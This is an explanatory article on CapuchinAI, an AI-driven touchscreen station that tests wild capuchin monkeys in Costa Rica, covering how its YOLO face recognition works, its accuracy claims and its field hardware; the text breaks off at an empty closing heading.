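# CapuchinAI: automated cognitive testing of wild capuchin monkeys

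## Why test monkeys' thinking in the wild, and what CapuchinAI is

CapuchinAI is a battery-powered box that gives learning tests to wild monkeys. It stands about 20 inches tall and holds a webcam, a touchscreen, a very small computer and a food dispenser. When a capuchin approaches, software detects it on camera and starts a video recording. If the monkey touches the screen, the box dispenses a slice of dried banana. Researchers at Emory University and the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) tried the box on white-faced capuchins in a Costa Rican forest, then described it in a paper titled *CapuchinAI 1.0*, published in the *American Journal of Primatology* on 28 July 2026. The four authors are Federico Sánchez Vargas, a doctoral student in anthropology at Emory; Sai Rakshith Potluri, a former research assistant at Georgia Tech; Jacob Abernethy, a computer scientist at Georgia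 Tech; and Marcela Benítez, an Emory primatologist and the senior author.

The paper covers two separate pieces of work. The team trained a model to tell six known capuchins apart by face (the individual-recognition model). It also took the box to the forest, where 16 monkeys tried it. There, the box ran a simplified model, the capuchin detector, which recognises that a capuchin is present but not which one. Tests that adjust to the particular monkey at the screen need individual recognition inside the box, and in July 2026 such tests were still only planned. *AI Opens New Era in Cognitive Studies of Wild Primates*, the Emory University press release that accompanied the paper, describes them in the present tense, so readers could easily think the box was more finished than it was.

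### Control against natural conditions

Researchers can't observe a monkey's thinking directly, so they have to infer what it has learned, remembered or decided from what it does. The inference is only as good as their knowledge of what the animal saw and what else might have caused its behavior. That knowledge is much easier to get in a laboratory, where an experimenter can test an animal alone, repeat a trial exactly and record every response. But a laboratory also removes rivals, predators and the search for food, which are the things a wild monkey uses its brain to deal with. "The primate brain didn't evolve in a lab," as Benítez put it in the Emory release. Psychologists use the term "ecological validity" for how closely a test matches the situations in which the animal normally uses the ability being tested.

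An experiment from Emory's primate centre shows how tightly a laboratory can control a test. Pokorny and de Waal (2009), in *Face Recognition in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, tested whether capuchins can tell other capuchins apart in photographs. They moved each of five adult monkeys from its group into a test chamber about a metre and a half long, where an opaque partition hid it from any monkey working in the other half. The monkey could reach a touchscreen through an armhole. The screen showed four pictures, and the computer chose the position of the odd one out at random. Touching the odd one out brought a high tone and a food pellet, while a wrong choice brought a low tone, no food and four extra seconds of waiting. The researchers cropped every photograph to the head and neck, replaced the background with grey and evened out the brightness, so that a monkey could not use differences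 in scenery or lighting to choose correctly.

The monkeys took nine months to learn the task on clip art. They then applied the rule to a large set of new photographs within the first 100 trials, which is good evidence that they were comparing faces and had not just memorised which pictures earned a reward. They could do this with photographs of strangers as well as of members of their own group. But these monkeys were captive, with no other monkey waiting to steal the pellet and with monkey chow available in their enclosure at all hours. Social life did interfere once, when a sixth monkey became the alpha, or top-ranking, male of his group during the clip-art training and from then on refused to take part.

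Field observation has the opposite strengths. *Cooperative rescue of a juvenile capuchin (Cebus imitator) from a Boa constrictor* (Jack, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack in July 2019 in Santa Rosa, another dry forest in Costa Rica. The research team happened to be filming young capuchins playing on the ground when a boa about two metres long caught one. The alpha male reached the snake roughly six seconds after the first scream and attacked it. The alpha female followed with a three-month-old infant clinging to her back, and another adult female bit the boa and pulled at the victim. A low-ranking male who had been sitting a metre and a half from the snake jumped onto a branch and gave alarm calls. The young monkey was free in under 20 seconds.

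No laboratory could ethically stage this attack. It is an unusually good record of what capuchins will do for each other, but much weaker evidence of why they do it. The females may have run in because the victim was a relative. Jack and colleagues went through the film frame by frame but could only narrow the victim down to three juveniles, two of them close kin of the females who did the most. Nobody can repeat the attack with an unrelated juvenile to see which monkeys would still help.

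In Knowable Magazine's *Meet the capuchin monkey*, the primatologist Susan Perry, who has studied white-faced capuchins in Costa Rica for decades, describes a field experiment with the fruit of the Panama tree. Capuchins take anywhere from ten seconds to over an hour to open one. Perry's student Brendan Barrett climbed the trees for fruits and carried them to a group whose range had none, so the team knew that infants born there were handling them for the first time. The team could then record every attempt by a young monkey and every chance it had to watch a more practised one. Both practice and watching others turned out to matter for learning. This is a proper experiment on wild animals, but people have to fetch the fruit and write everything down. Perry says of the work in general that her team watches monkeys all day but can't watch every monkey all day.

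CapuchinAI automates much of that labour. The screen can show every monkey the same shape, the dispenser can reward every correct touch in the same way, and the camera keeps a record. Researchers still cannot control which monkey turns up, how hungry it is, or which other monkeys are sitting nearby. The abstract of *CapuchinAI 1.0* describes making laboratory methods accessible in the wild, which seems fair for the on-screen task but somewhat overstated for the conditions around it.

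### Touchscreens before CapuchinAI

Touchscreens suit primate research because one computer can draw the picture, time the response, release the food and store the result, without an experimenter whose face might reveal the answer. Laboratories were using touchscreens to study working memory in chimpanzees by about 2000, and have since used them to study, for example, how willing apes and macaques are to take risks.

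Captive testing has also become less isolating. *Validating Urinary Neopterin as a Biomarker of Immune Response* (Lucore, Marshall and colleagues, 2022) describes capuchins at Georgia State University that live in social groups and walk into test boxes attached to their rooms on the days they choose to. The staff never withhold food or company to make them cooperate. Other laboratories have mounted screens in the animals' living quarters, and one such system uses face recognition to start the right task for each monkey. A Swiss team had already tried a touchscreen in the wild, with vervet monkeys in South Africa. The Emory and Georgia Tech team set out to combine automatic recognition and automatic testing in a forest.

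Sánchez Vargas describes the project as a continuation of the work of Frans de Waal, who co-authored the 2009 face experiment, directed Emory's Living Links Center and died in 2024. De Waal combined laboratory experiments with close portraits of individual animals, and Sánchez Vargas stresses the portraits. Researchers can learn more from a monkey's touchscreen score if they already know the animal's history.

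### The monkeys and the forest

White-faced capuchins (*Cebus imitator*) are Central American monkeys. An adult female is about the size of a house cat. According to the *Life History* page of Perry's field project, the Lomas Barbudal Monkey Project, they have the largest brains relative to body size of any primate except humans. Wild individuals can live past 30. A female first gives birth at about six and has a single infant about every two years. Females stay in the group they were born into, while males generally leave at about seven and may change groups several times. Older papers often call the species *Cebus capucinus*. The brown or tufted capuchins in the laboratory studies are a different species, so results from one may not apply to the other.

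Capuchins suit CapuchinAI partly because of their brains and partly because of their temperament. They handle, bite and pull apart whatever they find, which is useful when they have to discover a touchscreen unaided. They also live long, so researchers could in principle test the same individual over many years.

The trial took place in the Taboga Forest Reserve, in Guanacaste province. Tinsley Johnson, Benítez and colleagues (2020), in *High density of white‐faced capuchins (Cebus capucinus) and habitat quality*, describe the reserve as 516 hectares of protected tropical dry forest in northwestern Costa Rica (the Emory release mistakenly says northeastern). Sugar cane and rice fields surround most of it. Between late November and April it hardly rains and the average daily high is about 35°C, but a river and the farm's irrigation canals hold water all year. The researchers think this water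 supply may be why capuchins do so well there. They report at least 187 capuchins, a density two to six times that of other long-term study sites for the species.

Crowding brings conflict between groups, a form of competition that laboratory tests leave out. *Intergroup Encounters Among Wild White-Faced Capuchins (Cebus imitator)* (Kovalaskas, Colosimo and colleagues, 2026) reports 218 encounters between groups at Taboga in just under 5,000 hours of observation, or about one every 23 hours. At Lomas Barbudal, Perry's less crowded site nearby, earlier work found one every 84 hours for the group studied. In some encounters the groups only see or hear each other, while in others they chase or fight. Monkeys that come to a screen in this forest may therefore have had very different experiences earlier that day.

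Benítez co-directs Capuchinos de Taboga, a research project that has worked in the reserve since June 2017 with Costa Rica's Universidad Técnica Nacional, which owns the forest. Its field team follows one or two groups at a time, from their sleeping tree at about 5:30 in the morning to the tree where they settle at dusk. The project's database holds behaviour, hormone measurements, GPS tracks, sound recordings and census counts. The observers recognise individual monkeys by their physical features. For a recent study, *High temperatures are associated with decreased immune system performance*, the team collected urine from 54 individually identified capuchins aged from one month to about 35 years.

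Sánchez Vargas mentions 100 capuchins at the field site, well below the forest-wide estimate of 187. The smaller number most likely refers to the groups that the project follows. The Tico Times' *Costa Rica’s Wild Capuchin Monkeys Are Using AI Touchscreens* (2026) reports that the area has more than 14 groups and that long-term researchers concentrate on four. The three main study groups together had 60 to 80 animals in the years that Kovalaskas and colleagues covered.

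The database of observations of these monkeys starts in 2017, so it doesn't cover the "decades" claimed in the Emory release, though some of the project's field biologists have decades of experience with capuchins in the region. *The Ontogeny of “Twitter” Calls in White‐Faced Capuchins (Cebus imitator)*, a study of the monkeys' calls at Taboga, gives birth dates to within a few days for animals born since 2017 and only estimates for older ones. Nine years of near-daily records still provide a great deal of information about a wild monkey, but they cover less than one capuchin lifetime.

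### Getting used to the box, and learning what it does

Habituation is the process by which an animal stops reacting to people or a device as new or threatening. Close observation of wild primates depends on it. Webb (2014), in *Ecotourism and primate habituation*, notes that capuchins in Costa Rica over time become willing to come near humans and their buildings as they are exposed to them. The main study groups at Taboga have been used to researchers since 2017, and the team took the box to two habituated groups. Monkeys that are used to people may still be wary of a wooden box with a glowing front, so the team also had to find out whether they would get used to the box.

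Associative learning is learning that one event, such as touching a screen, goes with another, such as getting food. It is among the simplest kinds of learning that psychologists test, and the only kind the 2025 trial tested. In practice, a monkey must habituate to the box first, because a frightened animal never gets close enough to learn anything. But habituation doesn't show that the monkey understands the task, since it can be at ease on top of the box without ever connecting the screen with the banana.

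### From seed grant to published paper

The project began with a small grant and took four years to reach a journal.

- August 2022: Georgia Tech announced that Abernethy and Benítez had won a grant from AI.Humanity, a joint programme with Emory, for a proposal titled "AI Forest: Cognition in the Wild". Emory Anthropology (2022) gives the sum as $100,000. The proposal already contained the whole idea: stations that recognise individual monkeys in real time, test them over the long term, and let researchers compare the scores with natural behaviour and eventually with fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing.
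- After the grant: Abernethy and Potluri built the individual-recognition model, which named its six monkeys with more than 97% accuracy. Sánchez Vargas, who came to Emory in 2023, took on the job of fitting recognition, screen and food dispenser into one field station. The team lacked good enough video of the other monkeys to train the model on them, so Sánchez Vargas cut it down to the capuchin detector, partly in order to collect that video.
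- Summer 2025: the box spent two weeks in front of two groups at Taboga, and 10 of the 16 monkeys that tried it learned to get food from it.
- November 2025: the team posted *CapuchinAI 1.0* as a preprint, a version made public ahead of the journal's.
- 28 July 2026: the *American Journal of Primatology* published the paper, with the code and building plans for anyone who wants to make a station of their own.
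- Summer 2026: The Star's *In this Costa Rican forest, monkeys come face-to-face with AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, has the team about to pilot stations with a newer individual-recognition model and a set of harder tests.

Money also came from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, the US National Science Foundation, the Lewis and Clark Fund for Exploration and Field Research, Emory's Center for Mind, Brain and Culture, and the Leakey Foundation, a charity that funds research on human origins and gave its grant to Sánchez Vargas. The Leakey Foundation's *Capuchin AI* shares much of its text with the Emory release. These are the two fullest popular descriptions of the box, and they come from one of its funders and the university that built it, so their agreement adds little evidence.

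## How the software tells one capuchin's face from another

The individual-recognition model, Multiple Capuchins v1.0, draws a rectangle around each capuchin face it finds in an image and labels the rectangle with a name. Abernethy and Potluri trained the model on six monkeys, so it can name only those six.

### From GoPro footage to a trained model

The software was trained on high-quality GoPro footage of the six monkeys at testing platforms in Taboga. Undergraduates at both universities drew a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each face in thousands of still images and videos and tagged it with the monkey's name. Emory University shows four of the monkeys, Pele, Pedro, Pio and Pesto, with boxes around their faces.

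Anyone can draw a rectangle around a face, but naming the monkey takes someone who can tell Pedro from Pio. The model has no other information about who is who, so wrong names do lasting damage. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for wild Tibetan macaques in China, described in *TMacaque-FaceNet*, and had three experienced field researchers check the names. The three discussed the images they disagreed about and removed the ambiguous ones.

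During training, the software runs each labelled image through the model and compares the predicted boxes and names with the ones people supplied. It then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the error. After many passes through the images, the errors become small. A model can also reach small errors by memorising its training images, so researchers test it on labelled images kept out of training.

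### How YOLO works

Abernethy and Potluri built their model on YOLO, an open-source family of programs that find objects in images. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues introduced the first version in *You Only Look Once* (2015). Earlier detectors worked in stages. R-CNN, for example, proposed about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object, ran a classifier on each region and then refined the results. The whole process took more than 40 seconds per image. YOLO finds and labels all the objects in a single run of one neural network.

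The 2015 version works like this:

1. The software resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. If the centre of an object falls in a cell, that cell is responsible for detecting it.
2. Each cell predicts two boxes. A box consists of a position, a width, a height and a confidence score.
3. Each cell also predicts how likely each possible label is, assuming that the cell does contain an object.
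4. The software multiplies the label probabilities by the confidence score, which gives every box a score for every label.
5. It drops the boxes with low scores and prunes the duplicates.

The confidence score combines two things, whether there is an object in the box at all and how well the box fits it:

confidence = Pr(object) × IoU

IoU, or "intersection over union", is the area shared by the predicted box and the true box, divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. In training, the software can calculate the IoU from the hand-drawn box. A new image has no hand-drawn box, so the model has to estimate the confidence from the picture.

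The labels are apparently the monkeys' names, rather than ordinary YOLO labels like "dog" or "bicycle". Suppose a box has a confidence of 0.9, and the model gives Pele a probability of 0.8 and Pedro 0.15. Pele's score is 0.72 and Pedro's is 0.135. If the researchers set the minimum score at 0.5, the software draws the box and writes "Pele" on it.

Duplicates arise when a large face spreads over several cells and more than one of them produces a decent box for it. The software keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any others that overlap it by more than a set amount, then repeats this with the best remaining box. This step, called non-maximal suppression, added two to three percentage points to the accuracy of the 2015 version.

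That version also did badly on small objects close together, such as birds in a flock, because each grid cell could give only one label. This matters when monkeys crowd around food. Later versions use finer grids and have reduced this problem.

The software has to be fast because a capuchin may look towards a camera for only a second. Software that needed 40 seconds per image would still be working after the monkey had left, and could not keep track when one monkey pushed another aside. The first version of YOLO processed 45 images a second on a good graphics card, and a smaller version processed 155.

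A fast model can also check its answer over many frames. *A real-time, multi-animal model for automatic face detection and identification* (Yang, Wang and Cléry, 2026) describes a system for laboratory marmosets that records whichever name came up most often in the last 30 frames, or about one second. This voting removes occasional errors, but it helps much less when a shadow or an odd angle causes the same mistake in every frame.

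The capuchin model uses the seventh version. *YOLOv7* (Wang, Bochkovskiy and Liao, 2022), which introduced it, focuses on changes that make training more effective without slowing down the finished model. For example, parts of the network run several calculations side by side during training, and the software merges them into one equivalent calculation afterwards.

YOLOv7 comes in several sizes. The standard version has 36.9 million parameters and processes 161 images a second on a V100, a powerful data-centre graphics card. A "tiny" version for small devices has 6.2 million parameters and processes 286 images a second, but its accuracy on a standard collection of photographs is 38.7%, compared with 51.4% for the standard version. These percentages can't be compared directly with the capuchin result, because they come from a much harder test, with many kinds of object at all sizes and a score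 that also depends on how tightly the boxes fit. The speeds don't apply to the capuchin work either, because the six-monkey model was made to run on a laptop and the field station has only a Raspberry Pi, a far weaker computer.

YOLO also processes the whole image at once, including the background. Redmon and colleagues consider this an advantage because their model mistook background for objects less than half as often as a leading rival. But it is also a risk when identifying monkeys. If most of Pele's footage came from one platform, a model could learn to recognise the platform instead of Pele. Pokorny and de Waal used grey backgrounds to prevent real capuchins from relying on the same kind of cue. Gao and colleagues mapped which parts of an image most affected their model's answers, and found that these were mostly on the face. Emory and the Leakey Foundation mention no such check for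 the capuchin model.

### Precision and recall

A single "accuracy" figure may not distinguish between two kinds of mistake. The software can give a monkey's name to something else, which lowers precision, or fail to name the monkey when it is there, which lowers recall.

Suppose monkey A appears 200 times in the test images. The model identifies a face as A 198 times, and 194 of those identifications are correct.

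- Precision is 194 out of 198, or 98.0%. The other four times, the model gave A's name to another monkey or to something that wasn't a monkey at all.
- Recall is 194 out of 200, or 97.0%. The other six times, the model missed A or used another monkey's name.

Researchers can trade precision against recall by changing the minimum score. If the model named A only when its score was extremely high, it might do so 100 times and be right every time. Precision would be 100%, but recall would fall to 50%, so a high figure for one means little without the other. Low precision would do more harm than low recall in a station that adjusts its tests to each monkey, because a wrong name puts one monkey's answers on another's record, while a missed face may only mean a lost trial.

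Average accuracy can also mislead researchers studying a particular monkey. If the software identifies five monkeys with 99% accuracy and a sixth with 87%, the average is 97%.

### Which model scored 97%

*CapuchinAI 1.0* reports precision and recall above 97% for the individual-recognition model on still images, video and live footage. Having both figures makes this good result more convincing. It applies to the six monkeys in the training footage.

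The box in the two-week trial with two groups ran the capuchin detector, which did not identify individuals. Two of the best-known accounts wrongly attribute the 97% accuracy figure to this trial. Emory University's summary of the results credits it to "field tests of the prototype" at Taboga, and the Leakey Foundation says more explicitly that during the trial "the system identified individual capuchins with 97% accuracy".

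Both pages include evidence against their own claim. Each quotes Sánchez Vargas on how he changed the model for the field station ("I essentially dumbed it down") and says that the system recognised "any capuchin monkey — and only capuchins" instead of classifying individual faces. The trial results are further evidence, because sixteen monkeys tried the box and a model with six names would have had no correct name for at least ten of them.

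The news reports describe the 97% figure more carefully than the institutions do. The Tico Times attributes it to an early model trained on six known capuchins and calls the distinction important. The Star also attributes it to an earlier identification model, not the software in the trial.

The confusion probably comes from the words "live footage". Benítez and Abernethy traveled to Costa Rica to test the first version of the face-recognition software, so a model that names monkeys seems to have worked in the field, though not in the 2025 trial. The paper's summary adds to the confusion. One highlight presents the 97% model as "enabling fully automated, individualized testing in the wild", and the next mentions only that "a version of this model" went into the station, so few readers would realize that this version no longer identified individual monkeys.

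### Other primates, other models

A result above 97% is strong but not surprising for so few animals. Brookes and Burghardt (2020), in *A Dataset and Application for Facial Recognition of Individual Gorillas*, used an older version of YOLO to identify seven gorillas at Bristol Zoo. The table lists the capuchin model alongside that study and more recent ones on marmosets and macaques, although they don't all use the same measure. The gorilla figure is a "mean average precision", which summarises performance over a range of minimum scores, so it can't be compared directly with the others.

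| Study | Animals | Labelled data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CapuchinAI 1.0* | 6 wild white-faced capuchins | Thousands of images and videos | Precision and recall both above 97% |
| Brookes and Burghardt | 7 zoo gorillas | More than 5,000 face boxes | 92% mean average precision on single frames |
| Yang and colleagues, adults | 3 captive marmosets (father, mother, son) | 2,498 images | 93.2% precision, 96.4% recall |
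| Yang and colleagues, young | 2 captive marmosets (twin sisters) | 502 images | 97.9% precision, 97.5% recall |
| Gao and colleagues | 18 wild Tibetan macaques | 3,385 images | 96.3% accuracy on test images, 95.6% on 90 new ones |

The marmoset system is close to CapuchinAI in purpose, and its makers report that it already works with touchscreen tests. But its task was easier, because the marmosets entered a small space fixed to their cage door, with the camera about ten centimetres from the door, and wore collars with coloured beads. The model learned to recognise the beads along with the faces, and the live program gives the beads more weight. The precision and recall in the table cover beads and faces together. Yang and colleagues give more cautious figures for all the animals and ages, of above 82.9% precision and 91.5% recall.

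The journal eLife published three reviews of the first version of Yang and colleagues' paper, and all three raised doubts about wider use. One reviewer questioned whether a method that relied on isolating animals and small markers would work where many animals mix freely. Another thought the datasets were too limited to show robustness, and that the beads undercut the claim to identify animals non-invasively. The third couldn't see how other laboratories would use the method.

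The September 2026 version partly addresses this by having the model name the twins in video clips from their faces alone. It also adds a human comparison, which one reviewer had found missing. Technicians who check the animals every day averaged 95.8%, while laboratory staff ranged from 25% to 80% depending on how well they knew the animals. This comparison is useful because the alternative to a face-recognition model is usually a person watching video. However, the study is still little help in judging how well the model would work in a forest.

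The Tibetan macaques are a better guide. They live free on Mount Huangshan, although the researchers put out maize for them three times a day. Gao and colleagues filmed them from July 2024 to March 2025, at varying distances and in varying light. In their system, a YOLO model finds the face and a second network identifies the monkey.

The 96.3% figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because it comes from the best of 20 training runs and the software used results on the test images to adjust the training. The 90 new images, five of each monkey, are a better test, and the model identified 86 of them correctly. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. The team left out a nineteenth adult because it appeared too rarely to supply enough pictures. An earlier system for Japanese macaques, which Gao and colleagues cite, reached 83%, so high accuracy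 is not guaranteed.

### From six monkeys to a hundred

Six monkeys form 15 pairs that the model could confuse, 16 form 120, and the 100 at the field site form 4,950. Most pairs will look different enough to tell apart, but the chance that some look nearly identical rises quickly as the group grows.

Most of the macaques that the model confused with each other were of the same sex, and several pairs were also close in age. The model did worst with one female, whom it identified correctly only 87% of the time. When it got her wrong, it usually named a female relative of the same age. Capuchin groups probably contain similar relatives, since females stay in the group they were born in. The six-monkey result can't show how well the model would tell such relatives apart, unless the six happened to include some pairs that are hard to distinguish.

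The team is retraining the model on videos of the 16 monkeys that used the box in 2025. This should also help the model handle footage from the station's webcam, since the original footage came from GoPros. A monkey with its lips pressed to a touchscreen also looks different from one sitting on a platform.

### Faces the model was never trained on

A model with labels for only six monkeys cannot correctly name a seventh. It may still detect the seventh monkey's face with high confidence, because it is a capuchin face, and then give it the name of the known monkey it most resembles.

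This could lower precision considerably. In the earlier example, monkey A had a precision of 98.0%. If the test also included 200 appearances by strangers and the model labelled 20 of them as A, it would have applied that label 218 times, 194 of them correctly, and precision would drop to 89.0%. Recall would still be 97.0%, because the labels given to A's own appearances would not change. A test set containing only known monkeys would not reveal the problem.

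Unfamiliar monkeys will be common at Taboga, because the present model cannot recognise most of the 100 monkeys there, infants are born every year, and males move between groups. According to Emory University, if the model recognises a monkey, the station will show the next test in that monkey's sequence. An unfamiliar monkey will get the simplest task, touching the screen to receive food. This is a sensible default, but it requires the model to detect that a monkey is unfamiliar, and neither Emory nor the Leakey Foundation explains how it would do so or how often it succeeds.

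The capuchin team could raise the minimum score and treat any face below it as a stranger, but the software would then also reject known monkeys photographed from a bad angle. Another option is a second network that converts each face into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures of the same monkey. The software compares a new face with the stored ones and declares it unfamiliar if none is close enough. Such a system can also enrol a new monkey from a few pictures without retraining everything, whereas Yang and colleagues have to retrain their marmoset model whenever a family gains a member. The team could test either method fairly easily by leaving a few known monkeys out of training and counting how often the model gives them another monkey's name.

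### Repeated frames, changing faces

Video creates a problem for testing because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Ten seconds at 30 frames a second gives 300 pictures of one monkey in one pose. If researchers shuffle the frames and set aside a fifth for testing, each of the roughly 60 test frames has near-copies among the 240 left for training. This overlap, called data leakage, means the model can score well by memorising the clip.

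Yang and colleagues divided their marmoset images at random, which leaves their precision and recall open to this objection. Gao and colleagues took their test images from different videos and also tried to avoid neighbouring frames in the training set. Neither the abstract nor the popular accounts of the capuchin model describe how the team separated training from testing. The result on live footage is somewhat reassuring, since that footage can't have been in the training set, but it would be more reassuring if the footage came from another day, in different light.

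Capuchins' faces also change, so a project that follows them for years will have to recognise juveniles once they have grown up and males after fights. Yang and colleagues trained a model on their twins at seven months and showed that it still worked on clips from 11 and 16 months, which is encouraging but covers less than a year. They suggest including pictures from several ages in the training set. The Taboga station's own recordings can supply these.

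Training can partly compensate for poor light and hidden faces. Gao and colleagues randomly changed the brightness, contrast and colour of their images, added blur, and covered small patches to imitate leaves and branches. This widens the range of conditions a model can handle, although a covered patch only roughly resembles a fresh scar or soaked fur. Emory and the Leakey Foundation don't discuss how injury, wet fur or bad light affects the capuchin model. The team could find out by reporting its results separately for dawn and midday, or for wet and dry days.

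### Cutting down the labelling

Each additional monkey requires more labelled images. Gao and colleagues used an average of 188 images per macaque. At that rate, 100 capuchins would require nearly 19,000 images, and at the marmoset study's rate for adults, they would require more than 80,000.

Researchers in this field often complain about a shortage of data. *Beyond Humans* (2026), a study of face recognition across several species, had too few pictures of lemurs, golden monkeys and chimpanzees to train a dedicated face detector for them, so people marked both eyes and the mouth by hand in every image.

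Felipe Parodi of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues released *PrimateFace* in 2025 so that researchers would not have to start again with each species. It includes more than 260,000 images from over 60 genera, marked with boxes and facial landmarks, and models trained on them. The team used models to generate the labels and had experts correct them. The PrimateFace face detector scores 0.34 in mean average precision, against 0.39 for a comparison model trained only on human faces. In an interview for Earth Species Project's *What Can a Primate Face Tell Us?*, Parodi says that models trained only on humans failed badly on other primates. He estimates that researchers can set up an individual-recognition system with PrimateFace in under an hour. They would presumably need pictures of already identified animals to start with.

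For the capuchins, such tools could draw most of the boxes, but people who know the monkeys would still have to supply the names. Yang and colleagues filmed each of their twins alone, so that a single name covered every frame of a clip. Researchers can't arrange to film each wild capuchin alone, but an observer nearby who records which monkey is at the screen, and when, could save the students much of the work.

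## How the field station runs, from a monkey's approach to a slice of banana

The station taken to Taboga in 2025 did not need anyone to press a button. The monkey's behaviour determined what the machine did next, which the team calls a "closed loop".

### The box and its parts

Sánchez Vargas and Benítez built the case in Benítez's garage. They used pine planks, deck sealant, rubber insulating strips and plastic piping from Home Depot, and were still adjusting it at 11 p.m. on the night before their flight, according to Emory University. The finished box is about 20 inches tall and contains:

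- a webcam, which films whatever is in front of the box
- a 15-inch touchscreen, which shows the task and registers touches
- a Raspberry Pi, a complete computer about half the size of an iPhone, which runs the software
- a plastic food dispenser, which Sánchez Vargas 3D-printed with help from Emory's TechLab
- a rotary motor, which drives the dispenser

A lightweight battery pack powers the whole station for about eight hours, which is long enough for a research session. The monkeys are active until dusk, so a station switched on at dawn would run out of power in the early afternoon unless someone changed the battery.

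### One visit, step by step

The Raspberry Pi runs two programs at the same time. Sánchez Vargas wrote both in Python, a common programming language. One program watches the camera and the other runs the task, using a free toolkit for simple games called pygame. In outline, they work like this:

1. The camera program takes an image from the webcam.
2. It runs the capuchin detector on the image.
3. If there is no capuchin, it goes back to step 1.
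4. If there is a capuchin, it starts recording video and the task begins.
5. The task program fills the touchscreen with a blue square.
6. It waits for a touch.
7. It logs the touch and signals the motor circuit. The motor turns and a slice of banana drops.
8. It goes back to step 6, so another touch brings another slice.

The screen is apparently off until step 4. Nautilus' *What Happens When You Put an AI-Powered Banana Casino in a Monkey Reserve?* (2026) reports that it turns on when the software detects a monkey's face. No published account explains how a visit ends. Presumably the recording stops once the detector has found no capuchin for a while.

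Running the two programs side by side probably helps the monkeys learn, because animals connect an action with a reward most easily when the reward follows at once. The detector is slow, and a single program that alternated between the two jobs might not respond to a touch until it had finished processing the latest image.

The blue square covers the whole screen, so a monkey can't touch the wrong part of it. This suits a first encounter, when the researchers mainly want the monkey to get used to the box and discover that touching the screen brings food. But the program can't distinguish a monkey that has worked out this rule from one that leaned on the screen.

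### Why the detector recognises any capuchin

Sánchez Vargas simplified the individual-recognition model because the team lacked good video of most of the roughly 100 capuchins at the site. The capuchin detector reports only whether a capuchin is there.

Training a model to detect capuchins is much easier than training it to recognize individuals. Footage of any capuchin can be used, so pictures of Pele and Pedro also help the software detect monkeys it has never seen. The people who draw the boxes don't need to be able to tell the monkeys apart. Infants and newly arrived males cause no special difficulty.

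A task with few categories can be easy enough that a small model does almost as well as a large one. In *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?*, Ranjan, Kothawade and colleagues (2026) trained 12 YOLO models to find live and dead farmed salmon at the bottom of a tank. The largest model had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest, yet all 12 were between 93.8% and 94.8% accurate. Four of them passed 90% with only 400 training images. Dead fish are easy to tell from live ones because they float belly up, and a capuchin probably differs from a coati at least as plainly. But the faces of two capuchin sisters may differ very little, so a small model that detects capuchins well might do badly at identifying individuals.

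The detector must also ignore everything that isn't a capuchin. Emory University reports that the detector kept the station from activating when other wildlife approached, but gives no error rate. The popular accounts and the abstract don't report how often it missed a capuchin or mistook something else for one.

Without individual recognition, the station could log when a capuchin touched the screen but not which capuchin it was. People must have supplied the names in 2025, either by watching from nearby or by going through the video. A literature review, *Studying primate cognition in a social setting to improve validity and welfare*, describes identification from video as the usual method when researchers test primates in groups. It works but takes a lot of time, especially in the field or with small, fast animals like capuchins.

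### How each visit supplies training video

The station's recordings can help solve the problem that forced Sánchez Vargas to simplify the model. Every time a capuchin approaches, the webcam films its face at close range. Someone who knows the monkeys can then name the animal in each clip, and the team can add the labelled images to the training set, retrain the model, return it to the station and repeat the process with new recordings. The team has begun the first round with the videos of the 16 monkeys that used the box in 2025.

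These videos should be better training material than their modest picture quality suggests, because they come from the right camera and show the monkeys from the same angle and in the same forest light as footage from the next station will.

The station only collects video of monkeys that come to it. The boldest animals will soon have hundreds of clips, but the model will never learn the faces of those that stay away. Sixteen monkeys are only about a sixth of the 100 at the site.

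Missed detections could bias the training data. If the detector often overlooks infants on their mothers' backs, for example, the webcam won't record those visits, and the next training set will contain few infants. Later models could then keep missing them, and the recordings wouldn't show the gap. The researchers could check by leaving the camera running for a few sessions and comparing the full video with the detections.

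### What a small computer costs in speed

A network like YOLO has to do billions of multiplications for each image. A graphics card does thousands of them at once, whereas a Raspberry Pi relies on a small general-purpose processor. Ranjan and colleagues found that their fastest model processed 7.51 images a second on a Raspberry Pi 5 and 89 on an A100, a graphics card for data centres. These figures understate the A100's advantage in running the network, which took less than one of its 11 milliseconds per image. Most of the remaining time went on loading and preparing the picture.

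Older boards are slower still. *YOLOBench* (Lazarevich, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2023) timed more than 550 YOLO models on small devices, including a Raspberry Pi 4. Within a limit of half a second per image, the most accurate detector of human faces on that board was a version of YOLOv7, the family that the capuchin model comes from. This version had a quarter of the usual width and worked on images only 480 pixels square.

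In its public accounts, the CapuchinAI team doesn't name the model of Raspberry Pi or give the detector's speed. Judging by these measurements, a small detector would process roughly two to eight images a second.

That is fast enough to notice a monkey. Even at two images a second, the detector gets 20 chances to spot a capuchin that spends ten seconds in front of the box, and a half-second delay in showing the blue square makes little difference. Speed will matter more when the station has to keep track of individuals. If one monkey pushes another aside and touches the screen while the software's latest image still shows the displaced monkey, the touch goes on the wrong animal's record.

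Power also limits what the box can run. *Efficient Edge Deployment of Quantized YOLOv4-Tiny for Aerial Emergency Object Detection* (2025) reports that a Raspberry Pi 5 drew 7.1 watts while running a small YOLO model. At that rate, eight hours would use about 57 watt-hours, roughly the capacity of a laptop battery. CapuchinAI must also power a large touchscreen and a motor.

An accelerator, a separate chip designed to run neural networks, can increase speed. *Real-Time Conveyor Belt Defect Detection via Edge TPU-Accelerated YOLOv11 on Raspberry Pi* (2026) describes a Raspberry Pi 5 with a Google Coral accelerator that inspects a conveyor belt at an Indonesian cement works. Its designers chose images of 320 by 320 pixels as the best compromise between detail and speed. A similar chip might let CapuchinAI run a larger model, but it would add to the cost and take up space in the box.

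### Where the loop can fail

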